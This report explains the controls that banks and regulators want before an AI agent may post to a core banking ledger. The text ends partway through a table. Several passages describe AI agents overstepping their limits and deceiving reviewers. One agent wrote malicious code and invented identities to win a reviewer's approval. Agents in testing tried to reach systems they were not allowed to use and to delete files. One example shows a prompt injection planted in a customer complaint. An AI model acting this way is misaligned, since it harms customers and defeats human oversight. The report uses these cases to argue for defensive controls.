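# Preconditions for Giving an AI Agent Write Access to a Core Banking Ledger

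## What it means for an AI agent to write to a bank's ledger

A core banking ledger is a bank's system of record for customer accounts and balances, which means the bank treats it as correct when other copies disagree. If a phone app shows £120 and the ledger shows £85, the bank works from £85. Clerks once kept these ledgers by hand, and ordinary programs have written to them for decades. An AI agent is a newer kind of program, in which a language model chooses its own steps and calls tools to carry them out. According to the Hindustan Times, all the major US banks were using agents somewhere in their business by late 2026, including in payments and transactions.

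Write access to a bank's ledger is permission to cause a posting or otherwise change the ledger, directly or through another program. Banks, regulators and researchers want five controls in place before an AI agent gets this access: authorisation of each write, staged testing, traceability, audit logs that nobody can alter undetected, and rehearsed rollback.

### Double entry and posting

Banks record every movement of money at least twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. This is called double entry, and recording a balanced set of debits and credits in the ledger is called posting. *How we calculate balances* (2022), from the UK bank Monzo, describes a ledger built this way, in which total credits equal total debits.

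Suppose a bank has wrongly charged a customer a £35 fee. The refund is one posting with two sides:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fee income | £35 | |
| Customer's deposit | | £35 |

A deposit is money the bank owes, so a £35 credit to a deposit account increases what the bank owes by £35. Fee income is money the bank has earned, so a £35 debit in the same posting reduces it by that amount. The ledger still balances because the debit equals the credit.

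Balancing is a weak test of correctness, though. Ledger software can reject an entry whose two sides differ, but it can't detect from the sums that the £35 went to the wrong Mrs Jones, or that the original fee was right and the bank owed no refund, because those entries balance too. These are the sort of mistake an agent is most likely to make.

The general ledger sits above the customer accounts and holds the totals for the whole bank. *General Ledger*, a chapter by Wolfe in an old banking textbook, compares its keeper to a wholesale dealer in figures and the other clerks to retailers. The £35 refund appears there only as a small change in two totals, fee income and customer deposits. Staff reconcile the two levels by comparing records that ought to agree and accounting for any difference. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, tells its examiners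 in *Internal Routine and Controls* that deposit records should balance with the general ledger, that banks should update their records daily, and that people who originate transactions should not reconcile them. Reconciliation finds entries that reached one record but not the other, so it would not catch a refund to the wrong customer, which appears in both.

Many banks make the final updates to their ledgers in the evening. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority explains in its *Final Notice* (2014) to the Royal Bank of Scotland, NatWest and Ulster Bank that a program called a batch scheduler queues the day's jobs and runs them in the right order, and that the day's processing is complete when all balances are final. At such a bank, a refund made at ten in the morning may immediately change how much the customer can spend, through a temporary entry, but the permanent posting is made that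 night. Newer systems post in real time, though they may also run some work in batches.

### What follows from one refund

A write to the ledger first changes the available balance, the amount the customer can spend. Card payments depend on that balance within moments. Monzo's *Speeding up our balance read time* (2023) explains that if the ledger takes too long to return a balance, the card network may approve a payment on Monzo's behalf, before Monzo can check that the customer has the money or finish its fraud checks. The customer may therefore spend a mistaken credit of £200 before anyone reviews it.

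Monzo calculates overdraft interest on a separate balance, which excludes payments that have not yet settled and uses the time at which the ledger stored each entry. If a refund lifts an account out of overdraft, the interest the customer pays depends on the day the refund arrives. Each entry also has a second timestamp, which marks when it counts for accounting purposes. Before 2021, different teams at Monzo used different timestamps to add up balances. Monzo found that, even without any false entries, its backend and its data warehouse (the store it uses for analysis) could disagree, reconciliation reports came out wrong, and it might give regulators figures that did not match from one report to the next.

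The refund also appears on the customer's statement and, through the totals, in the bank's accounts and regulatory reports. These all take their figures from the ledger because it is the bank's authoritative record, so a wrong entry in the ledger makes them wrong too. Correcting the ledger later does not by itself correct a statement the bank has already sent.

In June 2012, batch processing failed at NatWest and Ulster Bank after a software change, showing how many systems depend on the ledger. The FCA counted 635 systems that the failure might have affected, 75 of them related to payments. Customers found wrong interest on their accounts and duplicate entries on their statements, and some companies could not finalise their audited accounts. At least 6.5 million UK customers were affected. No AI was involved, and one bad refund is far less serious than a failed batch. The comparison becomes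 closer as an agent posts more entries or gains the power to change how the ledger works.

### How an agent differs from a batch job

Programs already post to ledgers without a person approving each entry. For example, a batch job might read a list of accounts that staff have marked for fee refunds, look up the fee on each, and post the refund. Its programmers fixed every step in advance, so the same list always gives the same postings, and a reviewer can read the code to see why.

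An agent works in a loop. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step until it judges the task complete, as a team member at the bank Sygnum described it in an August 2026 opinion piece in Observer. No one sets the order of steps in advance. For one complaint, the agent might check the fee schedule and then the account history. For another, it might skip the schedule because the customer's message seemed to settle the matter.

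An agent also reads text that the bank did not write. A batch job takes its input in fixed fields, and a customer's remark in a comment field does not affect what the program does. An agent reads the remark as language, which can include instructions. A message saying "the branch manager has approved a refund of all fees since January" may be true, mistaken or an attempt at fraud, and the model has to weigh it with the rest of its input. Planting an instruction in such text is called prompt injection, and it can be done in documents as well as messages. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a digital bank's own language-model agents. Its payment agent takes the recipient, bank, account number, amount and purpose of a transfer from a customer's words or a photograph of a bill. A separate program then checks the fields against local banking rules, for example that the amount is not zero and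 the bank's name is valid. These checks stop malformed transfers, but a well-formed transfer to a fraudster's account would pass them.

An agent's actions can also depend on chance. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next and usually picks at random among the likely candidates. *Janus* (2026), a paper on controlling agents with payments tools, opens by describing such an agent as "a program whose next action is sampled." Testers therefore cannot assume that the same input will produce the same action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system, which leaves developers unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling.

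In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat a task. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model. The runs mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments (the values passed to each tool) were less consistent, with a similarity of 0.69 overall and 0.52 on vaguely worded tasks.

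Differences in arguments did not predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks. Many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another where the lookup ignored capitals. The same can't be assumed for a ledger, where the arguments of a refund are an account number and an amount. Yagubyan tested models from 2024 and 2025 at a default setting that leaves a good deal to chance, so current models may well vary less. But a complaint about a fee is much more like his vaguely worded tasks than his clear ones, and he found that the wording of the task affected the arguments more than the choice of model did.

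A bank can inspect the rules of a batch job before the first posting, but for an agent it has to rely on observed behaviour and on limits that other programs enforce. This difference in assurance does not make batch jobs safe or agents dangerous. A faulty batch job repeats its error on every account in the list, while an agent can notice an odd case that no programmer foresaw.

### Degrees of write access

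"Write access" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what stands between the agent and a customer's balance.

In the most limited arrangement, the agent drafts an entry and a person posts it. N3XT, a US bank for business payments, announced in its own release in July 2026 that its clients' AI assistants could draft payments while keeping to maker-checker, the rule that whoever prepares an entry may not approve it (N3XT, 2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, would call such a system a co-pilot. It reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that plans and executes transactions without a person approving each one. In practice, this distinction depends on whether the person reads the draft, since someone who approves everything within two seconds has left the decision to the agent.

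At the next level of access, the agent submits entries to a queue, and another program or a person releases them later. The delay lets a reviewer look at the queue as a whole. Four hundred refunds waiting at noon may be a sign of trouble where forty may be normal, even if each refund looks reasonable alone. The FDIC describes a related control, an automated hold on accounts that need special care, such as dormant ones. A teller can access the account, but a second person has to approve the transaction.

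With a restricted interface, the agent causes postings itself, but only through tools the bank has chosen. Nymbus (2026), which sells core banking software, announced such an interface in April with 19 tools, including customer lookup, money movement and debit card controls. Nymbus says each bank decides which tools to switch on, which staff roles may use them and where a person must approve. A narrower tool leaves the agent fewer decisions. If a tool accepts any account and any amount, the agent can use it to pay anyone. A refund tool can instead accept only a fee's reference and look up the account and amount in the ledger. The agent then decides only whether to refund that fee, and no longer supplies the arguments in which Yagubyan found the most variation.

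A fee refund never requires an agent to write directly to the database. Direct writes bypass the interface, where the ledger's software checks that debits equal credits, that the amount is within the cap and that the request is logged. An agent that can edit the underlying tables could raise a balance with no matching debit, or change an old entry in place. Stripe's *Ledger* describes the payments company's ledger as an immutable log of events, and direct edits would destroy that immutability.

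The widest access is the power to change the ledger's code or settings, such as the fee schedule, the interest rate or the cap on the agent itself, because one change can alter every later posting. The FDIC wants two authorised people to act before anyone alters a master file, and says that IT staff should not initiate transactions. Agents that write software can come near this level of access even if they only draft changes and never post an entry. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2025 the US bank BNY had an agent that found weaknesses in company systems, wrote code to fix them and then asked a human manager for approval. An agent should not be able to both post entries and edit the limits on its posting.

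### The fee-refund agent

The rest of this report uses the example of an agent that refunds wrongly charged fees through a restricted interface. A customer writes to complain about a £35 charge. The agent reads the message, fetches the account's recent entries, compares the charge with the fee schedule and decides whether the bank was wrong. If so, it calls the refund tool, which posts the debit and credit shown above, and it replies to the customer. If the case is unclear, it passes the complaint to a member of staff. Commercial products already work much like this. Salesforce, a business software company, announced a banking agent in 2025 that gathers the details of a fee reversal and follows preset rules to either process it or send it to a person.

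The agent posts up to 500 entries an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, and the bank caps each entry at £200. The cap does not by itself limit the total. If every entry were a £35 refund, an eight-hour day of 4,000 entries would come to £140,000. If every refund reached the cap, the day's total would be £800,000, or £100,000 for each hour a fault went unnoticed.

Before considering an agent's judgement, a bank needs to prevent lost replies from causing duplicate payments. Suppose the agent sends a £35 refund and the ledger posts it, but the network drops the reply. The agent can't tell that the refund succeeded, so it tries again and the customer receives £70. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that makes the ledger carry it out only once, however often it is sent. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to attach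 the key to a web request. When the ledger's software receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result and posts nothing, as API Evangelist's *Idempotency-Key* explains.

The key protects against a repeated request, but an agent can also repeat a decision. If it loses track of its work, rereads the complaint and decides again to refund the fee, it may send a new request with a new key. A safer design has the refund tool derive the key from the original fee's reference, so that a second full refund of the same fee carries the same key even if the agent has forgotten the first.

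### The bank's agents and the customers' agents

The fee-refund agent belongs to the bank, but customers' own agents can also cause postings by logging in with the customer's password and ordering a payment. In October 2026 several US banks blocked these agents. According to a legal update in the National Law Review, JPMorgan Chase announced on 13 October that it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Charles Schwab and Citigroup disclosed their own blocks on 16 October. Wells Fargo chose to allow them under new terms, effective 24 November, that put the risk on the customer. Nair, Basil and colleagues reported in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Reuters, 22 October) that Morgan Stanley had also blocked them. JPMorgan and Citigroup still permit read access, letting customers share data such as balances through approved providers.

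There was little evidence of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* noted that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and Schwab reported only 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week. The banks' technical complaint is still sound, because an agent with a customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer and leaves no separate trail. The banks also had a commercial reason to object, since agents could move savings out of accounts that pay almost nothing. That would cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in the National Law Review's update.

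JPMorgan was meanwhile piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Liability helps explain why banks treat outside agents differently from their own. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank changed its terms in November to make customers responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, while customers who use Citibank's own AI tools take on no extra liability. A bank can try to shift liability for a customer's agent to the customer, but it can't do so for the fee-refund agent, which acts on the bank's authority and can reach every account in its remit. Banks have also been tightening the limits on their own agents.

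### What each control is for

Suppose that one afternoon the fee-refund agent starts refunding fees that the bank had charged correctly. Authorisation limits the damage because the agent's mandate, the written limits within which it may act, allows only fee refunds of up to £200, and a check outside the model refuses anything else. If the bank had tested the agent on similar complaints, it would have had some idea of how often this happens. Traceability is the ability to follow a ledger entry back to its cause and a decision forward to all its effects. It helps the bank explain the fault, and might lead it from the mistaken refunds to a fee schedule that someone replaced at lunchtime. The audit log records what the agent proposed, what the checks returned, who approved and what the ledger posted. The bank can use it to prove its account of events to people who have no reason to take its word.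 Rollback returns software or data to an earlier state, so the bank can restore yesterday's fee schedule. The refunds stay in the ledger, and the bank corrects them with further entries, if the customers have not already spent the money.

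## Which documents ask for these controls, and how binding they are

Banks have to compile the preconditions for letting an AI agent write to a core banking ledger from several sources, because no single rule lists them. General rules on technology and internal controls are binding, but regulators wrote them with staff and ordinary programs in mind. Newer guidance on AI deals with agents more directly, though little of it is binding. The exact limits on an agent, such as the £200 cap on a refund, come from the bank's own policies.

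### General rules that already apply

A regulator can punish a bank for what its agent does even if no rule mentions agents. The FCA fined Royal Bank of Scotland, NatWest and Ulster Bank £42 million after their batch processing failed in June 2012. It applied a broad principle that requires a firm to be careful in how it runs its business and to have adequate systems for managing risk. A bank that let an agent post thousands of wrong refunds could face the same charge, and the agent's novelty would be a weak defence.

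The FDIC's instructions to its examiners are harder to apply to agents. Separating the origination of transactions from their reconciliation makes sense for software too, since an agent that did both could hide a mistake. But the two-person rule for changing a master file clearly refers to staff. A bank that wants a second agent to check the first has to decide whether this serves the rule's purpose, and then persuade its examiner.

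Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage their technology. It binds banks whether or not their software contains AI. Article 9 covers changes to systems, Articles 24 and 25 cover testing, and Articles 11 and 12 cover recovery, backup and restoration. Separate rules specify which transaction records a bank must keep.

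These rules are legally binding but give little detail about agents. For example, they don't specify how many fee complaints an agent should judge correctly before it may post a refund.

### The US guidance leaves agents out

US banks might look for details of these controls in the guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced most of the guidance in place since 2011. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The FDIC also adopted it.

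The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* would have fitted an agent badly in any case, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The fee-refund agent decides whether to refund a fee and calls a tool. The definition also excludes deterministic, rule-based software, such as the check that refuses any refund above £200, so the guidance covers neither the agent nor the program that restrains it. If the bank added a conventional statistical model to estimate how likely each complaint is to be justified, the guidance would cover that model but not the agent that acts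 on its estimates.

The exclusion removes less protection than it may seem to, because the guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). They will do so when they link insufficient risk management to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law, and a badly controlled agent could meet that test. The exclusion does leave banks and their examiners without a common description of good practice.

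IBM, which sells AI systems to banks, takes a more favourable view. It regards SR 26-2 as a baseline that can adapt as agents mature, because the agencies focused on outcomes and on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people independent of the developers. A bank can apply this approach to its agents, but doing so is voluntary.

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In July, CRA still described the request as planned. Such a request only gathers comments, so any resulting guidance would take longer still.

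### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. It took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices. Four concern the governance of the whole institution, and eight the management of AI systems, including risk assessment, testing, human oversight and the use of outside suppliers.

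Neither version is binding. Under the FSB's charter, its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB called the practices in the draft a menu. The draft also describes what financial institutions do rather than what they must do. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises institutions to compare their own governance with them (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The practices could plausibly gain force this way, since an examiner can ask why a bank's agent lacks a control that the examiner's own agency helped to recommend.

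The June draft was quite specific about agents. It suggested that institutions give each agent its own identifier, define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval, and have staff try to push it outside its limits. They would also record the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the outcome. For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the FSB listed further controls:

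- human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value
- restrictions on direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment
- audit trails of the agent's transactions

Read strictly, the second of these would rule out the fee-refund agent, which posts without a person in between. But the money in a refund doesn't leave the bank, so a bank could reasonably treat it differently from a payment. The approval threshold is easier to meet, but meeting it may achieve little. If the bank requires approval for anything above £250, an agent with a cap of £200 per refund will never need it, even if its refunds total £800,000 in a day. The draft also discussed ways to halt an AI system, but its steps for agents did not include correcting entries the agent had already posted.

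The FSB recognised that approval can be a formality. It advised institutions to investigate when staff approve all of an agent's recommendations unchanged, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also said that assessing agents is still "a live area of research", because a tester has to judge the steps as well as the result. For example, the fee-refund agent fails if it reads another customer's account, even if it then reaches the right answer.

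According to CNA, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, citing comments on the draft and growing interest from institutions. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For the fee-refund agent, a trigger might be a second refund to the same customer within a month, or a daily total well above the usual one. Such triggers would address the weakness of a threshold on single entries.

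The FSB also withdrew the June draft's suggestion that institutions adapt their human resources procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for any control that a bank copies from its rules for staff. A clerk who understands why the bank refunds fees will usually notice when an instruction defeats that purpose, but the bank can't assume an agent will.

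PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final report, that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank's approval of an agent should therefore apply only to a particular set of tools and instructions. If the bank later lets the fee-refund agent also change overdraft limits, it should assess it as a new agent, even if the language model is the same.

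Some evidence supports the FSB's concern. DIGIT reports a case study from the final version in which a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A test at one company shows that this can happen but not how often, and DIGIT's account does not suggest that the company lost any data.

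### Singapore's guidelines

Unlike the US agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, kept agents in scope. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records.

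Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 on 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, Sections 3 and 4 deal mainly with the responsibilities of boards and senior managers and with systems for identifying AI and rating its risk. Sections 5 and 6 cover AI from outside suppliers, staff skills, and controls over the life of each system, including human oversight, evaluation and testing, and cybersecurity.

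A Singaporean bank with a fee-refund agent would therefore have to list the agent in an inventory a year before MAS expects the bank to meet the standards for testing it. The inventory has to include each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. This order makes some sense, because a bank can't test agents it doesn't know it has. But the agent could be posting to customers' accounts throughout that year, tested only as the general rules require or as the bank itself thinks prudent.

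MAS wants banks to match their controls to the risk, considering the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. The Straits Times gives credit decisions and insurance underwriting as examples of uses that need stringent controls, and says a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails. The fee-refund agent falls somewhere in between, because each decision matters far less to a customer than a refused mortgage, but the agent acts alone and changes balances.

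MAS guidelines are less binding than law but more binding than the FSB's menu of options. Breaching a guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider a bank's compliance when it assesses the risk the bank poses.

The guidelines leave much about agents unsettled, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. It has already worked with financial firms on SAFR, a white paper proposing safeguards that operate while an agent is running. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises the white paper.

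Another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers at the outset, set checkpoints that require human approval, apply technical controls such as testing, and inform the people who use the agent. IMDA wrote it for every industry, so a bank has to work out what each recommendation means for a ledger.

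### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but it probably imposes few requirements on the fee-refund agent. The EU adopted it in 2024 and is bringing it into force in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. IBM notes that the Act requires a formal risk management system for these uses throughout the AI's life. For banks, the main high-risk use is assessing people's creditworthiness. The fee-refund agent does not do this, because it decides only whether the bank charged a fee correctly. An agent that changed customers' overdraft limits after judging their finances might well do so, even though it would write to the same ledger.

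The Act as adopted applies the duties on credit assessment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The timetable makes little difference to the fee-refund agent, because DORA already applies to the systems it uses.

The AI Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights. A wrong ledger posting may do little such harm but can still make the bank's accounts wrong, so a bank that used the Act's categories to decide which agents need strong controls would miss some that can damage its ledger.

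### What JPMorgan Chase says it is building

Banks' own policies have to fill these gaps, and few outsiders see them. JPMorgan Chase gave a fairly detailed account of its approach in a letter to the FSB dated 22 July 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out eight practices for governing agents.

Half of JPMorgan's recommendations concern what an agent may do. The bank recommends giving each agent a defined identity, delegated authority and only the access its task requires ("least privilege"). It suggests limiting the agent's environment, including which outside systems and other agents it can reach. It also recommends "zero trust", under which software checks each proposed action against the agent's authority before the action takes effect, and does not assume that the user, a retrieved document or another agent is reliable. Finally, it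 recommends escalation boundaries, where an agent must stop or ask a person, based on how serious and how reversible the action is.

JPMorgan's reason for checking at the moment of action is that some of an agent's behaviour is determined only while it runs, so a review before launch may not be enough. This reasoning is sound for small agents as well as large ones. The fee-refund agent, for example, might pass every test before launch and later receive a new kind of fraudulent complaint that the tests didn't cover.

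Another practice is attribution and traceability, so that the bank can tell an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software and see the basis for them. JPMorgan also wants the whole workflow, not only the language model, evaluated before launch and during use. For riskier agents, the evaluation would include attempts to get the agent to exceed its authority.

JPMorgan's "circuit breakers" practice covers ways to pause an agent, override it or revoke its access. The bank would also examine how an agent behaves when something it depends on fails. If the ledger stops responding, for example, the fee-refund agent should not keep retrying and make the problem worse. Where appropriate, it should pause, hand over to a person or return to a known safe state.

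The last practice is to make a named person accountable for the agent, which JPMorgan treats as separate from oversight. That person would own the agent, its approved use and its controls, but nobody would necessarily watch each action as it happens. The bank thinks spot checks may be enough for low-risk agents. It recommends keeping records that show who authorised each material action, under what scope, and how that authority passed from one agent to another.

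The letter is good evidence of what a large bank considers sensible, but weaker evidence of what it does. JPMorgan describes a framework it is "building today" for more advanced future agents, and concedes that many of these practices are new and not uniformly adopted across the industry. The bank was also writing to a body whose recommendations could affect it. Most of the practices come with phrases such as "firms should consider". The letter omits two of the controls that matter most for a ledger: making audit logs tamper-evident and correcting entries that an agent has already posted.

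### The documents compared

The table starts with the documents that have the most legal force. The last column covers testing, traceability, audit logs and rollback.

| Document | Date | Binding? | Which of the four controls it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Applied since January 2025 | Yes | Testing; backup and restoration |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024, in stages | Yes | Testing, traceability and logs, for high-risk uses |
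| MAS Guidelines | 7 October 2026, phased to 2027 and 2028 | Not law, but may count in supervision | Testing is among the controls MAS highlights |
| SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | 17 April 2026 | No | None for agents, which it excludes |
| FSB sound practices, draft | 10 June 2026 | No | Testing, traceability and audit trails |
| FSB sound practices, final | 15 October 2026 | No | The 12 practices include testing and documentation |
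| IMDA framework | January 2026 | No | Testing is among its technical controls |
| JPMorgan Chase's letter | 22 July 2026 | No | Testing, traceability, records of authority, return to a safe state |

### The dispute over prescription

Banks and their critics disagree about whether regulators should turn such lists into requirements. JPMorgan asked the FSB not to imply that every agent needs the same controls, and wants each firm to choose controls after assessing the risk. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, also asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate and based on principles, and opposed turning the FSB's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

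The variety of agents is a good argument against a single binding rule. An agent that drafts entries for a clerk and an agent that edits the fee schedule both have a form of write access, but a rule strict enough for the second would be needlessly strict for the first. The field is also changing quickly. The FSB's advice to treat agents as synthetic employees lasted only from June to October. If it had been binding, banks might have spent those four months fitting agents into their staff procedures before the FSB dropped the idea.

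A weakness of proportionality is that the bank rates the risk of an agent it hopes will save it money. One bank might look at a single £35 refund, find it small and easy to correct, and rate the fee-refund agent as low-risk. Another might look at 4,000 entries a day and a possible £800,000, and rate the same agent as high-risk. Both could be acting in good faith, but their customers would have very different protection.

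JPMorgan itself prefers a minimum standard when it has to depend on someone else's controls. In its letter, it asks for policy expectations that outside technology suppliers maintain "baseline minimum controls" and share enough information with the banks that use their agents. JPMorgan argues that this could speed up safe adoption and make practice more consistent. The same argument could apply to a bank's customers, who also depend on controls they can't inspect.

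Critics mainly fear that no existing rules will fully cover agents. American Banker's piece criticizes US agencies for leaving bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is less alarming than it looks because few people used generative AI in 2021, so the number of lawsuits must have started small. It also covers generative AI in general, not agents that post to ledgers specifically.

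The FCA's fine and DORA both suggest that the law already covers agents. But without a clear standard, a bank may not learn whether its controls were good enough until they have failed. The FCA issued its fine in November 2014, more than two years after the batch failure. A clear standard would be most useful before the agent's first posting, when the bank can still change the design easily.

A requirement can also be firm without dictating the technology. In its response to the FSB, the consultancy MSP Advisory proposed that an outside party should be able to examine a bank's documentation for the most important uses, and that a model's account of its own reasoning should not be sufficient proof of what it did. A bank could meet these requirements in many ways, and they would still apply after it changed its language model.

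The case for a small binding minimum of controls on ledger write access is stronger than JPMorgan and GFMA acknowledge. Some controls take roughly the same effort however risky the agent is, such as a separate identity for each agent, an idempotency key on each request and a log entry for each posting. A sensible risk assessment would almost certainly require these for an agent that posts to customers' accounts. Human approval, by contrast, adds staff work with every entry. Requiring a person to approve each £35 refund would remove most of the reason for having the agent, so the banks are right to want approval requirements that vary with the risk.

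## Authorising each write: identity, limits and approval

Authorisation is the only one of the five controls that can stop a particular wrong entry on its way to the ledger.

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether they may do what they ask. When the fee-refund agent calls the refund tool, it presents a credential, such as a cryptographic key, to prove that the call comes from it. The tool must still check whether the agent may credit £35 to this account for this fee.

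Software sometimes skips that decision. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check that the person cancelling a reservation held it. The agent cancelled the place of the member ahead, which moved the man from fourth to third, and could not undo the cancellation. A refund tool would have the same flaw if it verified the agent's key and then credited whatever account the agent named.

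*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an early proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, applies the distinction between identity and authority to payments. Identifying exactly who sent an instruction does not establish authority to move that sum from that account to that payee. No bank has to follow the proposal, but its reasoning applies equally to a refund.

Authorisation starts with how much access the bank gives the agent. Under the least-privilege rule that JPMorganChase recommended to the FSB, the fee-refund agent may only read an account's recent entries and the fee schedule, and call the refund tool. It does not need to be able to change a customer's address or open an account. The agent should also have its own identity. If it used a clerk's login, it would inherit all the clerk's permissions, and the bank could not tell their entries apart.

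### Why the check sits outside the model

Telling the agent in its instructions never to refund more than £200 is worth doing, but it is a weak limit because the model weighs the instruction with everything else it reads. The model may misunderstand the instruction, or a prompt injection in a complaint may override it. A separate program that checks the amount against the £200 limit never reads the complaint, so nothing the customer writes can make it allow a larger refund.

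Agents sometimes exceed their authority. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The runs were safety evaluations, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary work. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The evaluators caught these actions and nobody was harmed, but a bank that relies on a reviewer's approval alone could be deceived in the same way.

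The check also has to sit where the agent can't bypass it. SC Media warns of trading systems whose order limits are only suggestions in the user interface. A bank would make the same mistake if it enforced the £200 cap only in the screen its clerks use, because the agent calls the refund tool directly and the tool would accept any amount.

An outside check limits the damage from a bad decision without improving the decision. The program can confirm that a fee exists and that £35 is below £200, but it can't check whether a customer is lying about what the branch manager promised.

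### How SAFR works

The most detailed public design for such a check is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), the white paper that MAS published on 3 July 2026. Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and Visa, helped develop it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. In a passage quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, the white paper argues for checking each action while the agent works, because agents make so many decisions so quickly that traditional oversight of each action is "operationally impossible".

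SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision and its execution. To pass it, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes two of the envelope's fields. One gives the type, scope and details of the action. The other, the action trace, lists the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

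Four components then handle the envelope, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out:

1. **Agent identity** matches the proposed action to a registered agent. This happens before any other evaluation, so an unknown agent gets no further.
2. **The controls repository** is the bank's rulebook. It holds rules drawn from internal policy, regulation, product terms and the mandates that users have given.
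3. **The disposition engine** tests the action against the relevant rules and settles on one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** is a tamper-evident record of every such decision, to which the system can add entries but from which it can't remove any.

Boksic explains that among the rules in the repository, generic controls, such as exposure limits, are deterministic, while controls specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence, are often probabilistic. A bank would be wise to let a poor evidence score block a refund, but to enforce the cap regardless of the score.

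The four outcomes could apply to the fee-refund agent as follows:

| Outcome | What happens to the entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The checkpoint refuses it | The bank has already refunded this fee |
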